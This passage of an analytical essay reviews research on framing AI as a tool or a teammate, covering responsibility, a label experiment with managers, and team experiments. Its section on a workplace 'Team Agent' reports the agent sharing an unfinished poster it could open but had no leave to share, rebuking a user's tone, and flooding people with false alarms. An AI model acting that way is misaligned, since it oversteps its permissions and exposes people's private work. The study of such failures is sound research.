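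### The machine's status and the human's responsibility

The joint approach lets researchers make progress without first deciding whether a machine is a tool or a teammate. Morey and colleagues, for example, could measure how the software's predictions affected nurses' judgement without settling that question. The approach also includes conditions that the words "tool" and "teammate" tend to leave out. At Three Mile Island, the testing schedule and the missing indicators were as much a part of the system as the operators.

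A critic could reply that the idea of a machine teammate returns as soon as the machine counts as a cognitive agent. This is true of Xu and Gao, who want to turn AI into a "qualified teammate". The earlier *Transitioning to human interaction with AI systems* (Xu, Dainoff and colleagues, 2021) gives AI the dual role of tool and teammate. Similarly, McCarthy adopts the joint approach's focus on team performance and finds the teammate metaphor "particularly compelling" within it.

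Hollnagel and Woods define a cognitive system only by what it does. The definition does not require loyalty, equality or a place on an organisation chart, and a person and a checklist can form a joint system. Their approach permits the teammate metaphor without depending on it, but this neutrality gives designers less help in imagining a product. They still have to decide whether the autopilot should speak up or display a gauge, although they would know how to compare the two.

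Responsibility is a harder problem. If the whole system lost control of the descent, an airline could say that nobody in particular was to blame. Shneiderman wants a person or company to answer for each machine, but a joint system is neither a person nor a company.

Woods took up this problem in 1985, imagining a computer consultant that asks its user for data and returns a solution, which she can accept or reject. She is responsible for the outcome but may have no authority in practice. If she would face serious consequences for wrongly overriding the machine, she may accept whatever it recommends. Or she may protect herself by finding reasons to reject everything. Woods called this a responsibility/authority double-bind. He noted that people generally hand over authority and responsibility together when they refer a problem to a human specialist. Much of Elish's later idea of the moral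 crumple zone is already present in Woods's double-bind.

Woods would keep the human in charge and have the machine serve her more like a member of staff. It could warn her of side effects, remind her of something she had overlooked or criticise her plan, much as ExtendAI comments on an investor's reasoning. A defender of joint cognitive systems can therefore judge the whole system's performance and still hold a person responsible. The defender can also check whether she had enough information, time and authority to be held responsible fairly.

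Lundberg offers a framework for describing episodes in which control may pass between people and machines. An investigator who used it to describe the descent could show that the pilots had less than a minute to prevent the accident, while the manufacturer had years to change the display. That description would not settle how much blame each deserves, so an airline that adopts the joint approach still needs a law, a contract or a company rule to decide it.

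## Experiments that change only the label

A company that has decided who is responsible for an AI agent's work still has to decide what to call the agent. If Shneiderman's criticisms of the word "teammate" are right, managers who think of a machine as a colleague will check its work less carefully and feel less responsible for it. To test this, researchers have to keep the work the same and change only what they tell people about where it came from. Wiles and colleagues ran such an experiment in January 2026, and the budget drafts at the start of this account come from it.

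### How common the practice is

Wiles and colleagues first surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance. Of these, 31% said their leadership presents AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their company lists AI agents on its organisation chart, or on a "work chart" that shows people and AI systems together. An executive at a logistics company said one agent had a job description and performance targets, like anyone else. Rogelberg (2026), in *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, recalls that the software company Lattice announced in 2024 that it would onboard, train and manage AI "employees" like human ones, then withdrew some of their "rights" after a backlash.

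These percentages are shares of managers, not of companies. Over half of the managers worked for companies with more than 1,000 employees, and putting AI agents on a chart is more common in large companies. Of the managers who reported it, 31% worked for companies with more than 10,000 employees, compared with 17% of the others. The share of all companies that do this is therefore probably below 23%.

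Some companies use both descriptions. Among managers whose company has AI agents on a chart, 76% said their company presents AI as a tool and 51% said it presents AI as a teammate, so at least 27% reported both. These companies may use different words for different systems, or they may not have given the wording much thought.

### Identical drafts, three descriptions

About a week after the survey, the managers received five documents containing deliberate errors and had 20 minutes to review as many as they could. Those in human resources read job descriptions, and those in finance read budget documents. Wiles and colleagues varied the order so that the same document didn't always come last, when the managers were short of time.

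A random third of the managers read that they had used an AI tool to draft the documents. Another third read that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them, and the rest read that they came from Alex, a human employee who reported to them. The documents and errors were the same in each case. Of the 1,261 managers, 857 completed the task. Wiles and colleagues excluded 44 who failed an attention check, which left 813.

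They scored each manager's review with a measure called F1, which combines two others:

- Recall is the share of the errors that the manager flagged.
- Precision is the share of the manager's flags that marked real errors.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the documents a manager reviews contain 20 errors. She flags 12 passages, and eight of them are real errors. Her recall is 8 ÷ 20, or 0.40, her precision is 8 ÷ 12, or 0.67, and her F1 is 0.50. If she flagged every line, she would have perfect recall but very low precision, and if she flagged only one obvious error, she would have perfect precision but very low recall. Her F1 would be low in both cases. F1 is therefore a sensible measure of careful reviewing, but it differs from the share of errors caught, which here is 0.40.

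After the review, the managers said whether they wanted someone else to check the documents. They also divided 100 points of responsibility for the documents among themselves, their team, the AI system, the company's leadership and anyone else.

### Almost no difference on average

Across all the managers, the label made almost no difference to the quality of the review. The average F1 was 0.48 with the "AI tool" label and within 0.01 of that with the "AI employee" and "human employee" labels. The margin of error makes it unlikely that calling the AI an employee lowered the average score by more than about 0.04.

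The managers missed most of the errors whatever the label. Those with the AI tool caught 41% on average, even though they knew they were meant to review the documents and had no other work. The time limit explains some of this. A company that wants fewer mistakes in its budgets would probably gain more by giving its managers longer to read them than by changing what it calls the AI.

On average, managers divided responsibility as follows. The figures add up to slightly less than 100 because of rounding and the points that managers gave to others.

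| Who is responsible | AI tool | AI employee | Human employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager | 59 | 58 | 56 |
| The manager's team | 21 | 19 | 33 |
| The AI system | 14 | 17 | 0 |
| The company's leadership | 5 | 5 | 8 |

Managers accepted nearly the same share of responsibility in all three cases. When the drafter was a person, the team, which presumably included Alex, received most of the points that would have gone to the AI. The AI employee received three points more than the AI tool, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

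The managers gave 14 points of responsibility even to the AI that they had just read was a tool. Shneiderman expects people to shift responsibility to a machine when they think of it as a teammate. Calling the AI a tool evidently doesn't prevent this mistake, though it may make it slightly smaller.

The employee label also did not make managers want to give the AI much more power. Wiles and colleagues asked how much authority the company should give to an assistant like the one that had produced the drafts. About 42% of managers with the AI tool favoured letting it make at least some decisions without human intervention, compared with 48% of those with the AI employee and 66% of those with the human. The difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance. In this respect, managers treated ALEX-3 much more like software than like Alex. The label did make them more comfortable with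 the idea of managing an AI employee, from 58% among those who had the tool to 69% among those who had the AI employee.

### Companies that already have AI on the chart

The results were different for managers whose companies already list AI agents on a chart. The second column below is the average for the tool label plus the estimated effect of the employee label, and the last column is the employee label's effect in other companies.

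| Measure | AI tool | AI employee | Effect in other companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.44 | 0.37 | +0.015 |
| Errors caught | 37% | 30% | +1.5 points |
| Flags that marked real errors | 70% | 62% | −1.2 points |
| Asked for another reviewer when it could cost them | 50% | 72% | −3.1 points |
| Responsibility given to themselves | 51 | 42 | +0.5 |
| Responsibility given to the AI | 19 | 27 | +1.7 |

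Out of 20 errors, these managers would have caught about seven in drafts attributed to the AI tool and six in drafts attributed to the AI employee. Their reviews of drafts attributed to a human employee were no worse than their reviews of the tool's, so the explanation cannot simply be that people check less when they delegate.

Wiles and colleagues had a reason to expect this pattern. They argue that in a company that has never had an AI employee, the phrase is just talk. Once the AI has a place on the org chart, defined tasks and a shared inbox, the phrase describes something managers recognise, and they respond to it. In HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles says that someone who called her spreadsheet Steve might eventually blame Steve for her own mistakes. Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, reports that when something goes wrong at one company, people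 already ask why Kevin, an AI agent, made a mistake.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from a small group of managers. Wiles and colleagues do not give the group's size in their March draft. If these managers returned for the experiment at the same rate as everyone else, there were about 190 of them, or a little over 60 for each label, and fewer had an accuracy score. The effect on F1 differed by 0.084 between the two kinds of company, with a margin of error of about 0.08 either way, so the true difference could be close to zero or twice as large. The evidence is stronger for requests for another reviewer and weaker for responsibility, where shifts of that size would appear by chance more than one time in twenty.

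It also matters whether the researchers planned to look at this group before they saw the results, because each additional way of dividing a sample adds another chance of a false positive. Four independent splits would produce at least one about 19% of the time at the usual 5% significance threshold. Wiles and colleagues report four splits, by AI on the chart, daily use of AI, the technology industry and company size, and only the first affected accuracy. They present the other three as checks on the first, which is more defensible than searching for any group that would give a result.

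The researchers registered the study on 6 January 2026, three days before the main task began. The public registry entry, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), lists the three labels and the main outcomes but does not mention organisation charts. The detailed analysis plan is not public. Ragnar Heil, who works with Microsoft's Copilot, wrote in November 2026 about a newer version of the paper by Wiles and colleagues. He notes that the split by organisation chart was not the primary one they had registered. It may still have been a secondary one. The registered sample size, about 260 managers for each label, suited a comparison across all managers. To get about 260 for each label from companies with AI on a chart, the researchers would have needed about 3,400 managers in the final analysis, or a way to recruit such managers directly.

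Even if the effect is real, the experiment does not show that putting an AI agent on the chart caused it. Wiles and colleagues assigned the labels at random, but the companies chose whether to put agents on their charts. The companies that did so differ from the rest in other ways, such as seniority: 43% of their managers ranked below directors and executives, compared with 30% elsewhere. Junior managers may be more used to passing work up, and the checks on alternative explanations did not cover seniority. Managers in these companies may also have worked with AI agents that made few errors, and learned to read the agents' drafts quickly. In that case the experiment would have measured a habit that served them reasonably well at work.

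### Other differences between the descriptions

The study comes close to changing only the label, but the descriptions differed in two other ways. Managers in the tool group read that they had used the tool themselves and had only recently started doing so. Those in the AI employee group read that ALEX-3 had drafted the documents and had been on the team for six months. A manager who thinks she produced a draft with unfamiliar software has two good reasons to check it, apart from the word "tool".

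Neither difference can easily explain why only some companies showed an effect, since every manager in a group read the same kind of description, but both affect what the result means. Wiles told HCAMag that she would read an email drafted by ChatGPT before sending it because "it has my name at the bottom", which is a reason based on authorship. If a company's budget software produced a draft overnight without anyone asking for it, the manager who found it in the morning would not have written it, even if everyone called the software a tool. She might check it no more carefully than she would check a draft from ALEX-3.

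Shneiderman's supertools can be highly automated, so many of them would work like this. A better test of his claim would add a fourth group, whose members read that an AI tool had drafted the documents by itself and that the department had used the tool for six months. If they checked as carelessly as the managers who had an AI employee, the cause would be delegation to a machine. If they checked as carefully as those who had used a tool themselves, the word "employee" would explain more of the carelessness.

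The descriptions of ALEX-3 and Alex match more closely, since both had been direct reports for six months and both were on the chart. But the formal comparison between them is not a separate test. It assumes that the human label has the same effect in companies with and without AI on a chart, so it exactly reproduces the key estimates from the comparison with the tool.

### Asking for a second reviewer

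Wiles and colleagues asked managers twice whether they wanted another reviewer. The first time, saying yes carried no penalty, and almost everyone did. The second time, a manager who said yes gained three reward tickets if she had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost three if she had caught more than half. If she said no, she kept the tickets she had.

The rise from 50% to 72% comes from this second question. Matthew Kropp of Boston Consulting Group, one of the researchers, told Rogelberg that such requests amount to "passing the buck" and create extra work for colleagues. The later version of the paper compares this to the game of hot potato, according to Heil, and suggests that asking for another review protects a manager by showing she did not sign off alone.

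But the tickets rewarded managers for asking when they had done badly, and many had. A result in the draft's appendix suggests that the extra requests were mostly justified. Among managers with AI on the chart, the share who made the right choice, asking when they had caught too few errors and declining when they had caught enough, rose from roughly 51% with the tool label to 68% with the employee label. They may just have asked more often in a situation where asking was usually right, rather than become better judges of their own work, since their requests matched their opinion of how they had done no more closely than with the tool label. Still, part of a manager's job is to say so when she knows a document needs another look.

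The experiment did not include any second reviews, so it could not show whether a second reviewer makes up for the weaker first review. For a rough calculation of what could happen, suppose a second reviewer catches 37% of the remaining errors and managers request a second review as often as they did in the experiment.

- With the tool label, the first reviewer catches 37% of the errors. Half of the managers ask for help, and the second reviewers bring the total to about 49%.
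- With the employee label, the first reviewer catches only 30%, but 72% ask for help. The total is again about 49%.

On these assumptions the company ends up with equally accurate documents but pays for 22 more reviews per 100 managers. If the second reviewers also know that an AI employee wrote the drafts, and catch only 30% of the remaining errors, the total share of errors caught falls to 45%. Both totals are probably too high, because the errors that one reader misses are likely to be the hard ones. But the calculation shows why a drop in the first reviewer's accuracy doesn't necessarily make the organisation's work worse. Testing the whole chain of reviewers, as the joint cognitive systems approach recommends, would show whether it does.

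### From 16% to 18%, and from some managers to all

Most people who have heard of this experiment will have heard a simpler version. *AI agents are not your "coworkers"* (O'Donnell, 2026), in MIT Technology Review, said that people caught 18% fewer errors when the work came from an AI employee, and that "what's in a name matters". Neither O'Donnell nor Rogelberg mentioned that this applied only to managers whose companies have AI on their org chart.

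The researchers' publicity may have contributed to this. They and a fifth co-author, Lisa Krayer, published an article in Harvard Business Review on 6 May 2026. Insights@Questrom, the website of Wiles's business school, summarises it without the condition. Boston Consulting Group's summary of Kropp, Bedard and colleagues (2026), in *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, also omits the condition and gives the 18% figure as a result from a study of more than 1,200 managers. Krass, HCAMag and *We’re only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, all report that the label made little difference to most managers.

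The missing condition matters much more than the size of the percentage. The March draft gives a fall of 16% (a drop of 0.07 in F1, divided by 0.44), and the version Heil read gives 17%. Measured by errors caught, the fall in the March draft is about 19%. All of these figures describe the same modest change in a small group. For the whole sample, F1 fell by less than 1%, so a reader who applies the 18% to managers in general will be badly misled.

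The claims about morale have a similar problem. Rogelberg reports that managers in the AI employee group were 7% more concerned about AI replacing them and had 10% less trust in how their company would use it. In their summary of the article, Kropp and colleagues say the experiment showed that treating AI as an employee can erode trust and professional identity. The March draft supports this only with correlations from the survey. Managers whose leadership calls AI a teammate tended to worry more about their jobs and to trust the company less, but they were also more optimistic about AI. In the experiment, the label had no detectable effect on worries about job security. The published figures may come from a later analysis. Without one, the correlations could equally arise because companies with ambitious plans for AI both call it a teammate and give their staff reason to worry.

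Companies usually give AI agents names and titles to make employees more willing to use them, and the experiment found no sign that this works. But about 89% of managers in the tool group already wanted to adopt AI, which left little room for that share to rise. A fairer test would use people who are reluctant to adopt AI.

### Being told and being convinced

A label can affect people only if they notice it and believe it. Near the end of the task, Wiles and colleagues asked the managers to identify who or what had drafted the documents. In the tool group, 76% answered correctly, compared with 89% in the AI employee group and about 74% in the human employee group. About a quarter of the managers in the tool and human employee groups had either missed the description or forgotten it, and their reviews would make any real effect of the label look smaller.

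*What's in a Name?*, the label experiment in *Human Factors*, makes a related distinction between perceiving an AI as a teammate and being told that it is one. Experimenters control what they tell people but not what people believe. In another recent experiment, people read short descriptions of AI systems in assigned roles, but the assigned role did not determine which role they thought the AI had.

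This may be the best way to understand the organisation charts. A manager who already deals with an AI agent that has a title and an inbox has more reason to accept that ALEX-3 is an employee than one who first meets the idea in an experiment. If so, the word "employee" has little effect by itself, and most of the effect comes from the arrangements that make it believable. This is also a problem for definitions such as O'Neill's, which require people to recognise the machine as a member of the team. Researchers cannot create such a human-autonomy team just by announcing one, and an experiment that relies on the announcement may be testing people who never believed it.

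If the finding about charts holds up, Shneiderman is right that presenting machines as colleagues can weaken oversight. But he directs his objection at designers, who usually have no say in whether a customer puts an AI agent on a chart. The manager's employer decides that, though designers influence the decision through marketing. O'Donnell notes that since April 2026 Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released products for managing teams of agents, many of which they advertise as digital colleagues.

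### When working with AI brings more blame

In other studies from 2026, on "AI-induced human responsibility", people held someone who had worked with an AI more responsible than someone who had worked with another person. This appears to contradict the idea that an AI colleague takes responsibility away from people.

The two findings are compatible because the studies make different comparisons. The studies of AI-induced responsibility replace a human partner with an AI. An AI is much less convincing to blame than a human partner, so more of the blame remains with the person. Wiles and colleagues mainly compare an AI described as a tool with the same AI described as an employee. Managers could blame an AI employee more than an AI tool and still blame it less than a human colleague. Across all managers, the average number of points they gave themselves was 59 with an AI tool, 58 with an AI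 employee and 56 with a human employee. These averages fit this explanation, although the differences are small enough to be chance.

It also matters who is judging. Wiles and colleagues asked managers about their own responsibility, which people have an obvious motive to share. A customer or senior executive judging the manager has no such motive. If both findings hold, a manager with an AI employee could feel less responsible for its mistakes than she would for a tool's, while others hold her more responsible than if a person had made them. She would then have less reason to check the work, even though she would have more to lose if she didn't. This is close to Elish's moral crumple zone, except that the manager could have prevented the error but did not think it was her job.

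None of these experiments can establish who ought to be responsible. A distinction from the 2026 BritCHI conference on human-computer interaction separates what a system does, how people experience it, and what it should be held responsible for. Wiles and colleagues held the first constant by using identical documents, and measured the second. The managers who gave 27 points of responsibility to ALEX-3 were describing how they saw it, and the company would be wrong to treat that as a reason to excuse anyone. Equally, observers who blame a person more for working with an AI may be treating her unfairly, especially if she had no real chance to catch the mistake.

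Wiles and colleagues accept that companies will keep putting AI agents on org charts, and Kropp told Rogelberg that they are not advising against it. They recommend that each agent have a named human owner who answers for its work, that companies set minimum standards for reviewing important decisions, and that extra reviews add to careful checking instead of replacing it. These recommendations are very close to what Shneiderman wants from a supertool, and they don't depend on the label. But the experiment didn't spell out such an owner's role for anyone, so it provides no evidence that the remedy works. A simple test would be to tell some managers that ALEX-3 is their employee and that they will personally answer for any error left in its drafts, then see whether they catch as many errors as managers who used a tool.

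## Experiments with AI that behaves like a team member

ALEX-3 was only a name on a set of finished drafts. It never asked a manager what she wanted, offered her help or interrupted her. Researchers need machines that do these things to test whether team-like behaviour improves people's work, but many of the experiments that Hughes and Habli reviewed used something much simpler.

*Unraveling Human–AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2025) applies the usual standard for human teams to AI, so an AI teammate must have its own role in work that the other members depend on. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviews 133 studies and excludes those in which people only used an AI-supported tool. Whether a machine counts as a teammate also depends on whether it can act without being asked.

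### Software with a role of its own

Nancy Cooke, Nathan McNeese, Mustafa Demir and colleagues ran the best-known early experiments. Each crew had a navigator, a pilot and a photographer, who worked together by text message to fly a simulated remotely piloted aircraft and photograph targets on the ground. In some crews, the pilot was a computer program.

Each photograph required the crew to exchange information in the right order. The navigator told the pilot the height and speed limits at the target. The pilot and photographer then agreed on a height and speed that suited the camera. Finally, the photographer reported that she had a good picture, so the pilot could fly on.

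In results published in 2018, the researchers compared ten crews with the software pilot, ten with a novice human pilot and ten with an experimenter who knew the job well. The crews with the software scored about as well overall as those with a novice, but photographed targets less efficiently. The crews with the experimenter did best. The software's main weakness was communication. It could process only a limited range of messages and was poor at anticipating what the others needed to know, so they had to ask for information that a good human pilot would have volunteered.

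This program met Lou and colleagues' standard for a team member because it had its own role and the others could not finish the mission without it. Its failure also fits the argument for team-like design, because it could fly the aircraft but did not coordinate well with the crew. The experimenter's success is weaker evidence for that argument, because an experienced pilot contributes more to a crew than well-timed messages.

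Having the AI communicate more does not necessarily help. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), an AI served as thrust pilot, one of several fixed roles in a control task. It communicated more often and for longer than its human teammates. The people talked less than those in all-human teams, particularly when the task was hard, and their teams performed worse. The paper suggests that the reduced communication may have contributed to the poor performance, but people may also have had less to say because their team was doing badly.

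An AI can be better than people at its own job and still make the team perform worse. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi et al., 2026) cites a 2025 laboratory study in which this happened, because people trusted the AI less and coordination broke down.

### What a chat assistant added at Procter & Gamble

*The Cybernetic Teammate* reports a much larger experiment with a much less team-like system. Between May and July 2024, 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble, a consumer goods company, spent a day developing ideas, such as new products or packaging, for their own business units. Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Experts who did not know how each proposal had been produced then scored it from 1 to 10.

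| Who wrote the proposal | Proposals | Gain in quality over one person without AI |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 154 | – |
| Two people | 115 | 0.24 standard deviations (about 6%) |
| One person with AI | 155 | 0.37 standard deviations (about 10%) |
| Two people with AI | 126 | 0.39 standard deviations (about 10%) |

A gain of 0.37 standard deviations would lift an average proposal above roughly 64% of those that people wrote alone without AI. One person with AI did at least as well as two people without it. Adding AI to a pair raised quality by about 0.15 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance.

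The AI also changed what people proposed. Without it, research staff tended to propose technical ideas and commercial staff tended to propose commercial ones, but this difference largely disappeared when they used the AI. People who used AI also reported a larger rise in enthusiasm, energy and excitement over the day than people who worked alone without it.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested an ordinary chat assistant based on GPT-4, which people had learned to prompt in a one-hour training session. The assistant had no role of its own and did nothing until someone typed a request. The researchers conclude that AI can act as a "cybernetic teammate", but they acknowledge that this system was not designed for collaborative work.

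They call the AI a "teammate" because it supplied what a colleague would otherwise have supplied. They estimate that about 60% of its benefit to people working alone came from replacing parts of collaboration, since AI helped pairs only about 40% as much as it helped individuals. They call this estimate indicative, and it depends on the uncertain gain for pairs. But something can replace a colleague's contribution without being a colleague. A chemist with a good marketing handbook might also need less help from the commercial department, but nobody would call the handbook a teammate. Shneiderman could fairly claim the result as support for supertools, because each person directed powerful software and remained the author of the proposal.

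The experiment gives some support for keeping a human colleague alongside the AI. Pairs with AI produced a proposal in the top tenth about 15% of the time, compared with 6% for people working alone without AI. But Dell'Acqua and colleagues had not planned this as a main test, and the difference between pairs with AI and pairs without it could be due to chance.

### Agents in a shared workspace

Ju and Aral's *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) tested an AI agent that worked more like a colleague. People made advertisements in a shared online workspace, paired with either another person or an AI agent. The agent could exchange messages with its partner and work on the same advertisement. In the 2026 version of the paper, 2,234 participants produced 11,024 advertisements. Those who worked with an agent made 50% more advertisements per person than those paired with another person. Their advertisements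 had better text but worse images, and were more alike.

The productivity figure is per human worker, so a pair of people counts as two workers and a person with an agent counts as one. If two people together make ten advertisements, each has made five, and a person with an agent who makes 50% more than that has made seven and a half. The agent was therefore a much less productive partner than a second person, although it may well have been much cheaper.

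The agents also changed how people communicated. According to UNU's summary of an earlier version of the study, pairs with an agent sent 137% more messages, while people sent 23% fewer social ones. Ju and Aral's explanation is that an AI partner does not need the rapport, emotional support and repair of quarrels that keep a human partnership going. Skipping these saves time with a machine, but it could be a loss if people carry the habit over to one another.

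Ju and Aral tested an agent that can edit the shared work, which makes it more team-like than a chat assistant, but they compared it only with a human partner. To show that its team-like features helped, they would have needed a third group of people using the same model as an ordinary assistant. Without that group, the extra output could have come from the model's ability to write good advertising copy.

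### What happens between the people

A machine teammate can affect how the human members of a team deal with each other. Nixon, Choi and colleagues studied this in *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate* (2026). Students at the University of California, Irvine, worked in 33 small groups, each of which had 18 minutes to decide by text chat whether to send rescuers after a stranded climber. Halfway through, the students learned that the climber had ignored weather warnings. Seventeen groups had three students, and the other 16 had two students and an AI with the persona of a fellow student named Clever Lamarr.

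SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026) reports that the AI talked the most in all 16 of its groups, but its messages contained less new information than the students'. Students in the AI groups also responded less to what others had written, averaging 0.065 on a measure of responsiveness, against 0.098 in the all-student groups. They reported a weaker sense of belonging, 4.58 against 5.27, although that difference was of borderline statistical significance. The differences between the two kinds of group did not grow or shrink during the discussion.

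A simple explanation is that the AI used up the students' attention. They responded to it about as much as to each other, so when it talked a lot, they had less attention left for each other. The students also felt less valued in groups where the AI took up more of the conversation. But Nixon and colleagues did not vary how much the AI talked, so they cannot show that this made the students feel less valued.

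A more basic problem with the design, which the researchers acknowledge, is that the AI groups had two students while the others had three. People may behave differently with only one other person present. A group of two students without AI would have helped to separate the effect of the AI from the effect of having one fewer student. A group of three students, with one told to talk constantly, would have shown whether an annoying person does the same damage.

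Graffius (2026), in *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"*, adds that the AI was a small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, limited to 50 tokens a message, or roughly 35 to 40 words, which may partly explain why each message contained so little. He also points out that the study had no strong measure of decision quality, so the students might have made either a better or a worse decision while enjoying it less.

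Other research makes it less likely that the whole effect came from group size. Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova's *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (2024) reports two randomised experiments in which exposure to AI changed how people later interacted with each other. Such changes can be beneficial. *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings* (2026) cites a study of forecasting groups in which an agent called Infobot made the human discussion more balanced. Infobot was reactive, while Clever Lamarr had a persona that encouraged it to join in as a peer. The tasks were too different to compare directly, but the contrast suggests that designers can avoid much of the harm by making an agent speak less.

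An eighteen-minute session also cannot show how collaboration changes over weeks. In *Out of sync* (2026), student teams spent five weeks with either a "supportive" or a "cognitive" agent that decided for itself when to intervene. Teams with the supportive agent rated their collaboration lower at first but higher by the end.

Those students also used words such as "teammate" and "peer" more often in their written reflections, but they rated their agent less helpful than the other students rated theirs. The researchers caution that word counts do not prove how students thought of the agent. Still, a designer who judged the agents by how often students called them teammates could have chosen the one students rated less helpful.

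### Taking the initiative at work

In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026), Qadri, Denton and their Google colleagues studied the system that behaved most like a team member. The Team Agent had its own account at a large technology company and belonged to a particular team. It remembered that team's work, read its chats and documents, and could file bugs, schedule meetings or message people privately without being asked. More than 20 teams used it over five months, and it wrote over 11,000 responses in that time. In June and July 2026, the researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 of those teams.

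Some of what the agent did on its own was very useful. It found a software fault in a way that one user thought no human would have tried. A technical lead on another team asked it for a good design document, and it found one that a colleague had posted a month earlier and everyone had overlooked. The lead approved it.

The same readiness to act caused a lot of trouble. The agent mistook differences between successive versions of a document for contradictions and left comments demanding corrections, so several developers lost part of a morning to false alarms. It tagged a vice president in 16 separate engineering bugs. When a colleague asked how someone's poster was going, it posted a link to the unfinished poster, which its author had not wanted anyone to see. The agent did not distinguish between having permission to open the file and having permission to share it.

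One failure concerned responsibility. When someone asked for help in a group chat, the agent would often reply first. Colleagues then assumed that somebody was dealing with the problem and stayed silent, even though the agent's reply had not helped. Nobody had decided to make the agent responsible for the request, and this could happen whether people thought of the agent as a tool or a teammate.

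Some people also became guarded. The agent privately rebuked one user's colleague for the tone of a sarcastic joke, and another user felt a need to be "super positive all the time". Some teams moved sensitive conversations, including those about hiring, to chats the agent could not read. People eventually learn whether they can trust a human colleague with private remarks, but users could not easily tell what the agent had learned. One user asked it to respond less and it agreed, but she could not find out whether or where it had recorded the instruction.

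These accounts show what can go wrong but not how often it does. Qadri and colleagues deliberately chose people with both good and bad opinions of the agent, and 11 of the 17 were software engineers at a company keen on new technology. The study did not measure whether the teams worked faster or better. The agent's developers co-wrote the paper, but a separate group of researchers designed the study, conducted the interviews and analysed them.

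Shneiderman could argue that most of these problems would disappear if the agent waited for instructions. But some of its successes would disappear too, because people are unlikely to ask an assistant to look for a fault that nobody suspects. A designer could let the agent look for faults freely but restrict what it does about them, for instance by having it list them privately for one engineer to review. That would have prevented the flood of comments without losing the discovery.

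Qadri and colleagues similarly recommend that teams restrict an agent's initiative at first and extend it as the agent proves reliable, an idea that comes from managing new employees. They also want software that marks an agent's actions clearly and lets people undo them, which is close to the reversible actions that Shneiderman has recommended since the 1980s. They reject the choice between tool and teammate, and would treat such agents as a new kind of organisational participant that needs its own rules.

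### Better than the person or better than both

Whether AI improved the work depends on what the result is compared with. Suppose an accountant working alone classifies 70% of transactions correctly, software working alone classifies 80% correctly, and the two together classify 77% correctly. The software has helped the accountant, but the company would have had fewer errors if it had used the software alone. A combination must outperform both the person and the machine working alone to show that each adds something.

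*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, applied the stricter test of comparing people working with AI to whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. On average, the combinations did worse by 0.23 standard deviations, although they did considerably better than people alone, by 0.64. They tended to fall short of the better of the two in decision-making tasks, and did better in tasks that involved creating something. They also tended to beat both when the person was better than the AI, and to fall short when the AI was better.

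This makes sense if the person decides when to accept the AI's answer. An accountant who is better at the task than the software can usually recognise its mistakes, but one who is worse will overrule correct answers and accept wrong ones. Better conversation with the software would solve this problem only if it helped her tell which answers were correct.

The experiments in the meta-analysis date from 2020 to 2023, and AI has improved greatly since then. If the pattern still holds, there will now be more tasks where a person's involvement lowers average accuracy. This is a problem for both supertools and machine teammates, since both keep a person involved. A company might still want someone to take responsibility for the result or handle rare, serious failures, but it could not assume that this person improved ordinary results.

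In the Procter & Gamble experiment, AI also improved people's ideas but did not help them choose among them. Everyone produced five ideas, then chose one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about 50% of the time, while individuals and pairs with AI did so about 37% of the time. Picking at random would succeed 20% of the time. The gap between the best and worst of the five ideas was about the same with or without AI, so the worse choices were probably not due to the ideas being closer in quality. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that the AI may have flattered people's first ideas, or that people understood ideas less well when they had not developed them alone. The chosen ideas were still better on average with AI because it had improved the ideas enough to outweigh the worse choices.

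But Dell'Acqua and colleagues did not test proposals written by the AI alone, so they cannot show that people added anything to what the AI could do by itself. Many participants kept more than three-quarters of the AI's sentences in their final proposals. These participants may have contributed a great deal through their questions and their choice of what to keep, or the AI might have done nearly as well with only the original brief. Ju and Aral's comparison of two kinds of pair also lacks a group in which the AI worked alone.

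### A fair trial of tool against teammate

None of these experiments compares a good tool with a good teammate. The P&G study compares a tool with no tool, the aircraft and advertising studies compare a machine with a human partner, and the study of Team Agent has no comparison group. A fair trial would give both designs the same model, data and permissions. Participants in both groups would have the same task, deadline, training and authority to make the final decision. The researchers would also use one neutral name for both systems, because a label such as "employee" might itself affect the results.

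The two versions would differ only in how they behave towards people. Suppose both versions of a budget system can detect that a supplier is missing from a draft. In the tool version, the manager presses a button to check the draft and sees the omission in a list. In the teammate version, the system detects that she is about to send the draft, tells her about the supplier and asks whether she left it out on purpose. Both versions must be able to find the same errors. Otherwise, the trial would compare their ability to find errors rather than their ways of presenting them.

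Designers' preferences can also bias an experiment, because people who favor supertools may build a poor teammate for comparison, and vice versa. Each side should therefore build its own version, with an equal budget and time to test it on users.

The trial would also need to test managers alone and the AI alone, to show whether either combination beats the better of the two. Some drafts should contain errors that the AI cannot detect, since a helpful interruption about one supplier might leave the manager too confident about the rest. If several people share the work, the researchers should record how they communicate. The trial should last for months, because people take time to learn when a system's advice is worth following, and their own skills take time to fade.

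Such a trial would have to be large. By a common rule of thumb, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations requires about 16 ÷ d² teams in each group. Detecting a difference of 0.24, the benefit of a second person at Procter & Gamble, would take about 280 teams for each design, and detecting a difference of 0.15 would take about 710. With 16 groups in one condition and 17 in the other, Nixon and colleagues could reliably detect only a difference of about one standard deviation, so a study much smaller than the P&G one would probably miss any realistic advantage of either design.

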